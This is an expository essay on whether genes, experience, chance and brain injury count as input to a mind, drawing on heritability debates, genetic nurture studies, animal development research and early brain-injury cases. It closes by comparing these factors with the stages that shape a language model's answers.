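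According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology agree with Lewontin that heritability is misleading about the causes of human traits, but a few disagree. Sesardić strongly defends heritability, partly because he thinks that interactions may be small. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects instead that Lewontin's own examples fail to separate statistical effects from measurable factors. For instance, a head teacher who knows that two classrooms differ by 10 points still doesn't know whether to change the noise, the seating or the teacher.

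Lewontin's conclusion that we should stop estimating these quantities seems too strong. A farmer can use the heritability of milk yield to predict how much more milk the next generation will give if she breeds only from her best cows. But this prediction applies to a herd under similar conditions, and it doesn't divide any one cow's milk between genes and feed.

### Red hair and the school gate

Genes can also affect a child through the way other people treat her. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, quote an example from Christopher Jencks and colleagues (1972), who imagined a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school. The genes for red hair would then lower reading scores, and the usual methods would attribute the whole effect to genes. Suppose the excluded children all score 10 and the others all score 20. The heritability of reading is then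 100%, even though hair colour would make no difference to reading if the schools admitted everybody.

In a less fanciful case from Lewontin, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by it, and the people they reject earn less. Under the standard analysis, economic success would simply count as heritable.

In Jencks's example, the chain of causes starts inside the child, passes outside her and comes back in. A gene colours her hair, an official sees the hair and keeps her out of school, and she then doesn't see or hear the lessons that other children do. The effect therefore can't be assigned wholly to either side of the boundary between the child and her surroundings.

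Block deals with such cases by distinguishing direct from indirect heritability. As Lynch and Bourrat explain it, heritability is direct when the causes linking gene and trait stay inside the person's body, and indirect when they pass through the surroundings. Block counts only direct heritability, so the red-haired children's low scores would not be genetic.

Lynch and Bourrat object that Block gives no reason why the boundary of the body should matter to causation. They imagine a gene that makes children love the musty smell of books. Children who have it spend more time among books, read more and do better on IQ tests. Some geneticists would count this as a genetic effect, because the children chose the books, but would not count the effect of red hair. Lynch and Bourrat think this is inconsistent and would count both effects as genetic, since in both cases a genetic difference changes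 a child's surroundings, which then change her score.

Block's distinction also depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent. Suppose a gene blurs a girl's sight and so slows her reading. The effect is direct if the boundary is her skin. Sutton and Barto put the sense organs in the environment, so with their boundary the effect passes through the girl's surroundings and is indirect.

Lynch and Bourrat's preferred account doesn't depend on the skin, because all that matters is where the difference between the children began. They accept that it sounds odd to call the effect of bullying or exclusion genetic, but they reply that people wrongly take "genetic" to mean that a trait can't be changed or that nobody is to blame for it. That is a fair defence of their terminology, but it makes heritability even less useful as a guide to input. The red-haired children read badly because they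 had no lessons, so a difference can be entirely genetic in origin and still lie entirely in what reached the children through their senses.

### Genes that a child did not inherit

Nearly everyone agrees to call a genetic effect environmental in one case, when the genes belong to someone else. Suppose the girl has a brother who inherited their father's ordinary copy of the gene instead of the variant. If the variant makes reading tiring for their father, he may read fewer bedtime stories to both children. The boy's reading then suffers because of a variant he didn't inherit.

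Kong, Thorleifsson and colleagues (2018), in *The nature of nurture*, found a way to look for such effects, which they call genetic nurture. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of each pair, so the copies not passed on can affect the child only through other people. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* compares these copies to an adoptive parent, who also influences a child without passing on genes.

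Kong and colleagues studied 21,637 Icelanders born between 1940 and 1983, each with DNA data from at least one parent. They used 618,762 places in the genome where people commonly differ to build a polygenic score, which adds up many tiny associations between genetic variants and years of schooling. They took the weight for each variant from an earlier study, excluding its Icelandic participants. They then calculated one score from the variants each person had inherited and another from the parental variants the person had not inherited.

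A rise of one standard deviation in the inherited score went with a rise of 0.223 standard deviations in schooling. The same rise in the score for variants the parents did not pass on went with a rise of 0.067, about 30% as much. An inherited variant can act both through the child's own body and through the parent who also carries it, so Kong and colleagues subtracted the second figure from the first to estimate the direct effect, which was 0.157, allowing for rounding. The variance a score explains depends on the square of its effect, so counting only the direct effect cut the share attributed to people's own genes by about half, from 4.98% to 2.45%.

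The effect was nearly the same for fathers (0.066) as for mothers (0.067), so it is unlikely to arise mainly in the womb. Some of it may not be nurture, though, because people tend to have children with partners of similar education. As a result, variants that a father didn't pass on can be correlated with variants that the child did inherit, including some from the mother. After adjusting for this, Kong and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the 0.067 to genetic nurture.

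Later researchers have been more cautious about the cause. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, which uses a large Norwegian study of parents and children, notes that such estimates also pick up differences between groups within a population. For example, families from one region may share both certain variants and better schools. Baier and Lyngstad, in *Neither nature nor nurture*, also raise the possibility of "dynastic effects", in which a family passes down its social position over generations. The parents' variants would then predict the child's schooling even if nothing the parents did at home made a difference.

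*Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* (2026) compared 8,115 fraternal twins aged 7 to 19 from Britain, the United States, Sweden and Germany. Fraternal twins usually share a home, and chance determines which of their parents' variants each of them gets, so a genetic difference between them can't reflect different parents. Across the whole sample, a rise of one standard deviation in the polygenic score went with a rise of 0.16 to 0.37 in school achievement, depending on age and country, but part of this was due to differences between families. The size of that part followed no clear pattern by age or type of school system, and explanations of it are speculative for now, according to the paper.

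British data on 4,968 children and their parents show something similar for IQ. According to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, the scores for education and for cognitive ability predicted IQ less well once the researchers took the parents' genes into account. A third score, for non-cognitive traits that help people at school, had no detectable direct effect. Siblings seem to matter less than parents. *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* (Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2026) found no effects of siblings' genes on school performance in Norway at any age.

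It is therefore well established that studies of unrelated people overstate the direct effects of genes on schooling, but much less clear how much of the excess is due to what parents do. Either way, one person's genes can be part of another person's environment. The father's variant affects the brother through his surroundings, because he hears fewer stories. The same variant affects the girl both in her own cells and through her father, so its total effect on her includes a difference in input.

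### Chance in growth

Identical twins who grow up together still differ. In the height example, their correlation of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variance for everything they don't share. Geneticists call this remainder the non-shared environment, but it also includes measurement error and developmental noise, which is chance variation in growth that neither genes nor measured surroundings explain.

Fruit flies are good for studying such noise because researchers can raise many nearly identical animals in the same conditions. Linneweber and colleagues (2020) studied cells in the fly's visual system whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain. The amount of asymmetry varies from fly to fly and is not inherited. Flies with more asymmetric wiring walked more directly towards a visible object. This link disappeared when the researchers silenced the cells, and flies whose wiring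 they made asymmetric walked straighter. The wiring therefore seems to be a cause of the behaviour.

Other fly brains show how small or large these accidents can be. In one circuit, about 95% of ordinary flies have connections on the right side only and about 5% have them on both sides, according to *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain*. Among more than 6,000 fly brains photographed for *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila*, one had two copies of a nerve cell that normally occurs once on each side. In another, a fibre had crossed to the wrong half of the brain but still reached the matching area there.

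Genes affect how much development varies by chance. Mellert, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila*, found that certain nerve cells varied more and were more sensitive to temperature in old laboratory strains of fruit fly than in strains recently taken from the wild. So even chance variation is not a separate amount that we could add to fixed amounts for genes and surroundings.

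Small differences between mice can grow because a mouse's behaviour changes what happens to it next. Freund and colleagues (2013) kept genetically identical mice together in a large enclosure and measured each one's roaming entropy, which is higher when a mouse spreads its time over more places. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming entropy explained 20% of the differences between the mice in the growth of new cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

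For *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, researchers put radio tags on 38 female mice and tracked them for 12 weeks. The differences between individuals grew over time, as some mice kept roaming widely and others settled down. To sharpen the contrast, the researchers compared 15 mice of each kind and left out the other eight. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that a slightly bolder mouse explores more, that exploring changes its brain, and that this change leads it to explore even more.

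The 20% is a correlation, so the mice with more new cells may have roamed more because of those cells. We also can't call the other 80% noise. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that even among genetically identical mice, pups whose mothers cared for them differently also differed in behaviour and in new brain cells. Some of what looks like chance in an adult mouse may therefore have started with unmeasured differences in the nest.

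Whether noise is input is partly a matter of notation. We could add a random term w to the drug equation:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Mathematically, w works just like the dose u, and engineers often treat it as another input. If all the random events happened before the record starts, we could include them in the initial state instead.

For a real brain, whether a chance event counts as input depends on where it occurs. If molecules jostling inside a fly's growing nerve cell push one of its fibres to the left, nothing has entered the cell or the fly, so the event is not input to either. The misplaced fibre then becomes part of the fly. If one mouse happens to find a tunnel that another misses, the tunnel is input to the first mouse in the ordinary sense, although chance led it there. "Noise" means what we couldn't predict, so it can include both kinds of event.

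### Dividing up one child's reading

None of this rules out measuring a cause's effect on a single child. Suppose the girl would score 20 on a reading test at age ten with neither the variant nor the stroke, 16 with only the variant, 14 with only the stroke, and 4 with both. She has both, so it makes sense to say that the stroke lowered her score by 12 points, from 16 to 4. In practice, we could only estimate these scores from other children.

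We can also say that the variant lowered her score by 10 points, since she would have scored 14 with the stroke alone. But 12 and 10 add up to 22, and she lost only 16 points. If we count the variant first, it accounts for 4 points and the stroke for 12, but if we count the stroke first, the stroke accounts for 6 and the variant for 10.

Someone who wants a single answer could average over the two orders, as the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing the gains of people who work together. The variant's share would be 7 points and the stroke's 9. The rule is consistent and may be a fair way to divide a bill, but it divides the difference between this girl and an imagined girl who scores 20. A different comparison would give different shares. The rule also leaves out the 4 points she did score, which depended on her other genes, her teacher, her food and everything else she needed to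 read.

We can say that genetic differences account for a certain percentage of the variation in reading ability in a particular population at a particular time. We can also say how many points a cause added to or took from one child's score, compared with a stated alternative. But we can't conclude from either that 60% of her reading ability is genetic, or work out how much of her mind was input. A gene's effect can reach a child through the lessons she did or didn't get, and the share left over after genes can include accidents inside her own cells.

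Shares of variation also leave out whatever everyone has in common. If all the children in the girl's class learn the rule about s and h from the same lesson, the lesson explains none of the variation in who knows it, even though none of them would know it without being taught.

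## Is an early brain injury input?

Suppose a man who has never studied Latin swallows a pill and can speak the language an hour later. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, takes this example of a "Latin pill" from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Few people would say that the man had learned Latin, although the pill came from outside him and affects much of what he says afterwards. In another version, he bangs his head on a low beam and gets up speaking Latin. Like the pill and the blow, the girl's stroke altered her mind without teaching her anything.

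### Why the pill doesn't teach Latin

Fodor thought of learning as a rational process. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) quotes a passage in which he says that an experience from which we learn a concept must give us evidence about what the concept applies to. A child could learn the concept of a cow from meeting cows, because they give her evidence of what counts as a cow. Fodor contrasts this with getting the concept from surgery, a pill or a knock on the head, which give no evidence about cows.

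Some experiences resemble the pill even though they come through the senses. According to *50,000 Innate Concepts*, Fodor held that a specific experience can trigger an innate concept through a "brute-causal" process, whereas learning is "rational-causal". If hearing a loud bang somehow made a baby able to think about triangles, the bang would still not have been evidence about triangles.

Fodor took this much further and concluded that nobody ever learns a concept. To learn the concept *green or triangular*, he argued, a person has to test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. But she can't consider that hypothesis unless she already has the concept. He saw no other way of learning a concept, so he thought that concepts must come from brute biological processes. If he is right, a child's first encounter with a cow is like a blow to the head in one respect,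 because any concept she gains from it is caused by such a process and not learned.

Margolis and Laurence answer with the example of a dancer who misses the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance. She watches others perform it, gets the sequence partly wrong, and corrects her idea of it a step at a time. When she notices the last missing move, she knows what the whole sequence must be before she has put it together in her mind. She has the evidence before she has the finished concept, so the learning isn't circular. The dancer could already think about each of the moves, so the example leaves open how anyone learns a concept that has no parts. But Fodor claimed to know without any experiment that concept learning is impossible, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) also rejects his conclusion, using ideas from computer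 science and information theory.

The girl's reading lesson counts as learning whether or not Fodor is right. She could already recognise s and h and hear the sound they make together, and she learned that those letters stand for that sound. Fodor's argument is about acquiring concepts, so it doesn't rule out learning facts with concepts one already has.

### Unlearned but not innate

Nobody wants to call the man's Latin innate just because he didn't learn it, but that conclusion is hard for the philosopher Richard Samuels to avoid. He holds that a psychological trait is innate if psychology needs the trait in its explanations but can't explain how anyone acquires it. A chemist might be able to explain what the pill did, but a psychologist could only record that the man took it, so his Latin would count as innate. Ritchie mentions a more realistic case, in which people become psychopathic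 after an illness or accident damages their brains.

Samuels therefore adds that an innate trait must arise in the normal course of development. People don't normally get Latin from pills, and most babies don't have strokes, so this excludes both. But it is hard to say what "normal" means. If it means common, then lead poisoning is normal in a town where every child drinks water from lead pipes, yet its effects are still not innate. The girl's gene variant is rare, but its effects seem as good a candidate for being innate as those of any other gene. Samuels could say that development is normal when nothing interferes with it, but we would then need to know why a clot interferes with the girl's development and a copying error in her grandfather's DNA does not.

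Ritchie defends the older and simpler idea that "innate" means "not learned". He points out that both sides of the debate about innateness accept that children learn and that something unlearned makes this possible. They disagree about whether children start with a few general ways of learning or many specialized ones, such as one for grammar and another for faces. For this debate, anything a child didn't learn counts as something she started with. Pills and lesions are no problem for the definition, because neither side uses them to explain how children normally develop. Ritchie leaves it to the two sides to say which unlearned processes are relevant. This protects his definition only by setting injuries aside, so we still have to decide whether the stroke counts as input.

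The abstract *Innateness* suggests a better answer. Psychologists usually contrast "innate" with "learned", while biologists contrast it with "acquired". These contrasts differ because we can acquire things without learning them, such as cuts and scratches, or a language if we could get one from a pill. The girl's stroke was also acquired but not learned.

### Would different content have made a matching difference?

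The pill and the beam both give the man Latin without teaching him, but in different ways. Suppose the pill contains the grammar and vocabulary of Latin in a chemical code, so that one error in the code would leave him with one wrong verb ending, and a Greek pill would have given him Greek. The change in him is content-dependent, because different content in the pill would have changed him in a different and matching way. The change the beam made was brute-causal, since it did not work through any content, and a harder beam would not have given him Greek.

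Content-dependence is therefore a weaker condition than learning. The pill passes the test of content, because if its maker had slipped in a nonsense word, the man would believe that the word was Latin. But he would have no reason to believe it, so the pill fails Fodor's test of evidence.

"Matching" also has to mean more than "varying together". Lead can take the place of calcium in nerve cells and disrupt the signals between them. Its effect varies with the dose, and children with more lead in their blood tend to do worse on intelligence tests. A clot in a different artery would also have left the girl with different problems. But neither the lead nor the clot has any content. One way to check for content is to change the form of the cause while keeping its message the same. A teacher can write the rule about s and h on the board or say it aloud, and the girl learns the same rule. The teacher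 can also use the same chalk to teach a different rule. Lead has no message that we could keep the same while changing the metal.

One event can cause both kinds of change. Suppose a car knocks a boy down, injuring his brain, and he is afraid of cars from then on. If a horse had hit him equally hard, he would have had the same injury but a fear of horses. The fear is content-dependent, and the accident gave him some reason for it, whereas the injury is brute-causal. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because brain damage can also make a child more anxious about everything. We therefore need to apply the test to each change in his mind rather than to the whole accident.

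| Change and its cause | Did the cause come through the senses? | Would different content have made a matching difference? | Did it give evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing a rule after a reading lesson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speaking Latin after a pill with a chemical code | No | Yes | No |
| Having a concept that an experience triggered | Yes | No | No |
| Fearing cars after a road accident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
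| Brain damage from the same accident | No | No | No |
| Learning more slowly after lead poisoning | No | No | No |
| Reading differently after a stroke | No | No | No |

### Damage that changes what a child can learn

An injury without any content can still affect which content a child later takes in. The best-known evidence concerns the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead.

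In 1999 researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults with early damage there. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days. The other had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. But from the age of three the first patient took little notice of punishment, and as a teenager she stole from her family and from other children. The second turned to petty theft after he left school. Both lied often and could not keep a job. Unlike healthy players, neither patient learned during a gambling game to avoid choices that paid well at once but lost more in the end.

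People who suffer similar damage as adults also make bad decisions, but they can usually still state social rules. The two patients injured early in life did badly even when the researchers only asked them to talk about moral dilemmas. They reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do. The researchers suggested that these patients might never have acquired the social knowledge that people injured as adults still have.

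Two patients are too few to show how often this happens. Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, studied all seven suitable patients on the Iowa register whose prefrontal damage occurred before birth or up to the age of five. Five had serious social problems but broadly normal intelligence, a sixth had both social and wider intellectual problems, and the seventh had no significant impairment. Seven other patients, with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes, did not show this pattern. However, the psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew the study's purpose, which could have affected the ratings. Two of the seven with prefrontal damage also closely match the 1999 patients in sex, cause and age at injury, so they are probably the same people, in which case the two studies are not independent.

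Anderson and colleagues also retell the story of J.P., born in 1912, whose right frontal lobe a surgeon found to be either absent or badly shrunken. By the age of two or three he was wandering more than a mile from home. His father scolded and whipped him, but the habit lasted into adulthood. J.P. heard the scoldings and their message was clear, so they were input by nearly anyone's definition, even though they didn't have their usual effect.

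Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, compared early and late damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of this region. Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*, gives the sizes of the groups:

- eight patients with damage to this area by the age of 16;
- nine patients with early damage elsewhere in the brain;
- six patients whose damage to this area came in adulthood;
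- twelve healthy people.

The data on the last two groups came from an earlier study. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that everyone answered yes-or-no questions about 50 imaginary situations. Some of these set a selfish act against a moral rule, such as harming an annoying boss. The patients with early damage to the area approved of such acts more often than any other group, while those with adult damage rejected them about as often as healthy people did. But the early patients gave normal answers when asked whether to lie to save others from physical harm, so they were not simply careless about morality.

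Approval was highest among patients whose damage came before the age of five. But there were only eight patients, so each age group was very small. Also, someone who says she would harm her boss may never do it.

The researchers propose that this area helps children learn from how other people react. A child who grabs a toy finds out that the other child minds, and perhaps that the teacher does too. Once she has learned this, later damage to the area doesn't remove what she learned. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses another possibility, that distant parts of the brain need a working connection to this area to grow normally. If the first explanation is right, the patient missed a lesson that the people around her were trying to teach, whereas under the second, the injury disrupted the growth of other parts of her brain. Both could be true,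 and the studies of moral judgement don't show how much each contributes.

In either case the injury acts like the second channel in the drug example, because it changes the response to everything that comes later. What a child loses also depends on what she would otherwise have learned. The same damage might keep a child in Tokyo from learning one set of manners and a child in Paris from learning another. Those manners come from the people around the child, so the difference doesn't make the damage content-dependent.

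### Language after a stroke around birth

Later experience can also change what an injury does. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (2022), Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues studied 15 people aged 9 to 26. All had had a stroke around birth that damaged a large part of the left side of the brain, where nearly all healthy adults process sentences. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy siblings.

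Each person lay in a scanner, heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant", and pressed a button if the sentence was correct. They also heard the same sentences played backwards, so the researchers could separate the brain's response to language from its response to sound. All 12 siblings used mainly the left side of the brain for the sentences. Of the 15 people with strokes, 14 used mainly the right side, in areas that mirror the usual ones. The exception was one of the two people with the smallest strokes.

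They also understood the sentences well. In the scanner they were correct 95% of the time and their siblings 97%, a difference that could be due to chance. On four tests of language outside the scanner, the groups differed significantly only on the easiest, where they scored 98% and 99.7%. Adults seldom do so well after a comparable stroke. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* notes that the right side of an adult's brain can take over language from the left only to a limited extent. Newport and colleagues think that young children can recover because both sides of their brains still take part in processing sentences.

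So early damage seems to be worse than late damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but less harmful in the language areas. We can't predict the effect of an injury from the child's age alone.

Fifteen people is a small sample, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Newport and colleagues also left out anyone with seizures that resisted treatment or with other conditions affecting the brain. They chose tests that put little strain on memory, because the people with strokes had mild problems with short-term memory and speed. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, children who have had such strokes often do worse than others on standard language tests well into middle childhood, although much of the gap is due to epilepsy. *Against cortical reorganisation* points out that most patients have lifelong problems with movement,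 thinking or behaviour. Newport's study is good evidence that the right side of the brain *can* support language after an early stroke, but not that a typical patient has few lasting problems. It also tested spoken language, so it doesn't show how well the girl would read.

All 15 people had heard English at home since birth. Their strokes affected where in the brain they processed sentences, while the speech around them determined which language they learned. If their parents had spoken only Polish, they would have learned Polish, probably on the right side too. If they had heard no language, the right side would have had none to process. The study included no children who had strokes but heard little speech, so it doesn't measure how much experience contributed. More experience of the right kind is not always enough. The Iowa woman spent part of her adolescence in treatment centres that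 tried to correct her behaviour but didn't help her.

### Closing one eye

A child can also suffer lasting changes because something fails to arrive. In classic experiments in the 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched one of a kitten's eyelids shut for the first two or three months of its life. When they reopened the eye, nearly all the cells in the part of the brain that first processes vision responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for the same time had no such effect. Covering a kitten's eye with a translucent material that let in light but no clear shapes did much the same harm as closing the lid.

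These cells changed because the usual patterns did not reach them, not because anything struck or poisoned them. An absence can sometimes be input, though this is not obvious. Parents who have told a babysitter to phone if anything goes wrong can learn from a silent phone that the children are all right. In the drug equation, "no dose" is the value u = 0. We could say that the closed eye supplied a long series of zeros through the ordinary channel, and that these zeros changed how the brain responded to everything the eye saw later. If so, an ordinary channel can change the structure of a mind without injury.

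The kitten's brain was responding to more than the lack of input from the closed eye. Hubel and Wiesel also raised kittens with both eyes closed. If each eye lost its connections only because it supplied no input, these kittens should have lost the connections of both. In fact most of the cells still responded to the eyes, although many did so abnormally. The usual explanation is that the two eyes compete for connections, and that a closed eye loses many of them only when the other is open.

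The effect of closing one eye also doesn't seem to depend on what the other eye sees. A kitten that watched birds all day would lose the use of its closed eye just as one that watched mice would. By the test of content, then, the loss is brute-causal. Other experiments on the same part of the brain suggest a content-dependent change. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported on kittens raised in the dark except for some hours each day inside a striped cylinder. Some kittens saw only vertical stripes and others only horizontal ones, and their cells came to respond mostly to lines near the orientation they had seen. Later researchers disagreed about the size of this effect. If it is real, changing the orientation of the stripes changes which lines the cells respond to, much as changing the teacher's rule changes what the girl learns.

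Not every such deprivation is damage. Doctors often treat a child's "lazy" eye by covering the stronger one for some hours a day, so that the weaker one regains its influence on the brain. The patch withholds input from one eye to make the other eye's input more effective.

The stitch in the kitten's eyelid altered its brain by changing the input to its mind, but the stitch was not itself input. The girl's clot, by contrast, acted directly on her nerve cells and would have killed them even if she had gone on seeing and hearing as before.

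### Injury before there is a mind

Some strokes happen before a child can see or hear anything. *Against cortical reorganisation* uses "perinatal stroke" for strokes between the middle of pregnancy and the end of the first month after birth. The nerve fibres that carry signals from the senses form working connections with the outer layer of the brain at around 24 weeks of pregnancy, and many researchers doubt that a fetus could be conscious before then. Strokes at 21 and 38 weeks could therefore both be called perinatal, although only the second might happen to somebody with a mind.

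The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that each of us is an embodied mind, and that we begin to exist when our brains can first support consciousness. If he is right, a stroke at 21 weeks does not happen to the girl, because she does not exist yet. McMahan still holds that an injury to a fetus can harm the person who exists later, since she will have interests that the injury frustrates. This seems right. If a builder fits a stair badly and it breaks ten years later under a six-year-old girl, he has harmed her, although she did not exist when he did the work. Harm requires that someone end up worse off than she would have been, but not that she existed when the cause occurred.

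On this view, oddly, a slightly larger clot that prevented any mind from forming would seem to do less harm than the smaller one, because there would never be a person for it to harm. McMahan himself has written about such paradoxes. People who think we are living organisms can avoid this one, because they believe the fetus was already the girl, so either clot would have harmed her. But they have to accept that she existed for months without a mind.

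An event can harm somebody without being input to her mind. According to the recipient argument, an event is input only if there is a mind for it to reach. The stroke at 21 weeks was over before the girl had a mind. It left a gap in the tissue that her mind came to depend on, and that gap was already part of her initial state when she first became aware of anything. The faulty stair, by contrast, was still outside the child when it broke under her.

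That doesn't make the gap innate. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain describes nativists as people who think that certain concepts or knowledge belong to our initial state or develop from it without external input. But if the initial state is the condition of a mind when it begins, it can include accidents as well as inheritance. The girl acquired the gap from a clot, and an identical twin might not have had the gap.

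### In what sense was the stroke input?

Suppose the girl had her stroke a week after she was born, when she could already hear her parents and probably had some kind of mind. The clot came from inside her body, unlike the cause of lead poisoning or a car crash injury, so the stroke was input in the broad sense only if we move the agent's boundary from her skin to her nerve cells.

In the narrower sense that fits a lesson, the stroke was not input under either boundary. It gave the girl no evidence and had no content that could reach her through her senses or in any other way. If her teacher had been wrong about s and h, she could have found out by reading more words, but the stroke contained no claim that she could check.

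The difference matters when we try to explain a person by what other people put into her. The two Iowa patients grew up in the same homes as their brothers and sisters, and their parents gave all the children a good deal of time. Even with a complete record of what those parents said, we could not tell which of their children would learn from it.

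## What corresponds to genes, experience and injury in a language model?

Nobody could list everything that shaped the two Iowa patients, but the developers of a language model can come close, because they write its code and choose what it reads. Seven things affect the answer that a finished model gives, in this order:

1. The design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect.
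2. The random starting weights. A computer generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same weights again.
3. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text.
4. Later training on examples of good answers and on feedback about the network's own answers.
5. The developer's standing instructions, which come before anything the user writes.
6. The user's text.
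7. The random choice of words. The network gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate piece of software picks one, as if by rolling a loaded die.

Which of these count as input depends on what we take the agent to be. It could be the training process, which starts with random weights and ends with trained ones. It could be the trained weights, which turn any context into probabilities for the next word. Or it could be the running conversation, which includes the weights, the standing instructions, everything said so far and the software that picks the words.

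| What affects the answer | If the agent is the training process | If the agent is the trained weights | If the agent is the running conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Part of the agent | Part of the agent | Part of the agent |
| Random starting weights | Initial state | Earlier cause of the initial state | Earlier cause of the initial state |
| Pretraining text | Input | Earlier cause of the initial state | Earlier cause of the initial state |
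| Later training | Input | Earlier cause of the initial state | Earlier cause of the initial state |
| Standing instructions | Too late to be input | Input | Initial state |
| User's text | Too late to be input | Input | Input |
| Random choice of words | Too late to be input | Input | Chance inside the agent |

The last row may look odd. Suppose the model gives "ship" a probability of 60% and "boat" 40%, and the software picks "boat". The network then reads "boat" as part of its context, so "boat" is as much an input to the weights as the user's question is. But if the agent is the whole conversation, the choice happened inside the agent, just as the jostling of molecules in a nerve cell happens inside the fly.

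Some of these entries have exceptions. Developers may train a new model on users' conversations, and the users' text then becomes part of that model's training input. When developers train a model on feedback, the model often writes the answers that people then judge, so a chance choice of words can affect what it learns.

### Was pretraining its evolution or its childhood?

An online essay, *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, compares pretraining to evolution, the trained weights to DNA, and a conversation to a life. On this view, ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a US president only the way a child knows to pull her hand away from a hot oven. In its own "life", it learns only what the user tells it.

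This mapping gets the order right, because the weights exist before the conversation starts and stay the same throughout it, just as the girl's genes stay the same from day to day. It also distinguishes the model from the process that made it.

But evolution passes on a genome, not learned connection strengths. A reader pointed out below the essay that a brain has trillions of connections between nerve cells, while the genome has only billions of letters, so it can't specify the strength of each connection. The reader guessed that about 99.9% of what people know, measured by those strengths, comes from their own experience. The essay's author replied that a short program can do a great deal. That is a fair point about length, but the comparison with pretraining still fails. A genome can build a brain that is good at learning about presidents, but it contains nothing about Lincoln, whereas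 pretraining puts facts about Lincoln into the weights. The author later withdrew most of the essay.

We could instead compare pretraining to childhood. Both change the strengths of connections in ways that depend on the content of the input. If all the training text had said that Lincoln was a king, the model would have learned that. The order of learning may also be similar. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, cite a study in which language models learned to make verbs agree with their subjects in plain statements before they did so in questions, as children do. They also warn that it is unclear what counts as a "younger" model, which could be one trained on less text, simpler text, or the same text fewer times.

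Pretraining is unlike childhood in both how it starts and what follows it. The girl was born with a brain that inheritance had already organised, but a network usually starts with random weights. People also keep learning after childhood, while an ordinary conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged. If a user teaches the model an invented spelling rule, it can apply the rule until the conversation ends, but the rule won't carry over to the next one. A conversation is therefore more like a person's short-term memory than her adult life. The network also can't choose what it reads next during pretraining, whereas a child can ask a question or fetch another book.

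Other mappings mix the two. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, compares human evolution to instruction tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to follow written requests. Kumar proposes that evolution gave people a bias towards following instructions, and that this bias is why adults can often do a new task correctly the first time someone explains it. He cites experiments in which children copied an adult's pointless actions while chimpanzees skipped them, and others in which young dogs followed human pointing better than wolf pups of a similar age. The dog experiments suggest that selection can produce such a bias. The experiments with children are weaker evidence, because the children had already been taught for years.

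Even if Kumar is right, the stages come in a different order. The girl would have had this bias before her first lesson, but a model gets its instruction tuning after pretraining, which supplies most of its training text.

Another comment on the essay compares evolution to researchers' search for better designs, DNA to the training code, and a person's development to training. Turing's scheme was similar, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The comment's mapping seems the best of these, because each generation inherits a way of building a learner, and the learner then gets its own experience. It doesn't always hold, because developers sometimes start training a new model from an old model's trained weights, so the new model also inherits some of what the old one learned.

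### Selection among models

Chemla and Nefdt use a version of this last mapping to answer an argument about children. Some linguists think children could not learn a language from what they hear unless they were born with biases that suit language. A critic might reply that language models are general learning machines that learned language from text alone.

Chemla and Nefdt answer that every learner has biases. Suppose a learner has seen "The dog is hungry" become "Is the dog hungry?" and must turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question. She could move the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause. Her one example fits both rules, so her choice depends on her inductive bias. Networks have such biases too. In one experiment that Chemla and Nefdt cite, some network designs favoured rules based on how the parts of a sentence nest, while others, given the same examples, favoured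 rules based on word order.

The critic could accept this and say that a model's biases are nothing special, just those of an ordinary learner taken off the shelf. Chemla and Nefdt's main argument is against this reply:

1. Training optimises a model by adjusting its weights.
2. Developers also optimise models by selection. They test many designs, build on the ones that do best and drop the others.
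3. Much of this selection has been for success at language.
4. The surviving models are therefore not a random sample of learners, and their biases suit language.
5. So their success does not show that people learn language without inborn biases for it.

By one estimate, laboratories and companies have tested millions of models. Developers use benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, to help select which designs to keep. When somebody finds a kind of sentence that models get wrong, it becomes a new test, and developers prefer later models that pass it. The test can therefore affect which designs survive even if no model trains on it.

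Chemla and Nefdt say that to use machines as evidence against inborn biases, we would have to pick learners at random from those with no specific bias for language, then show that they learn language as people do, from the same input. They know of no attempt to do this.

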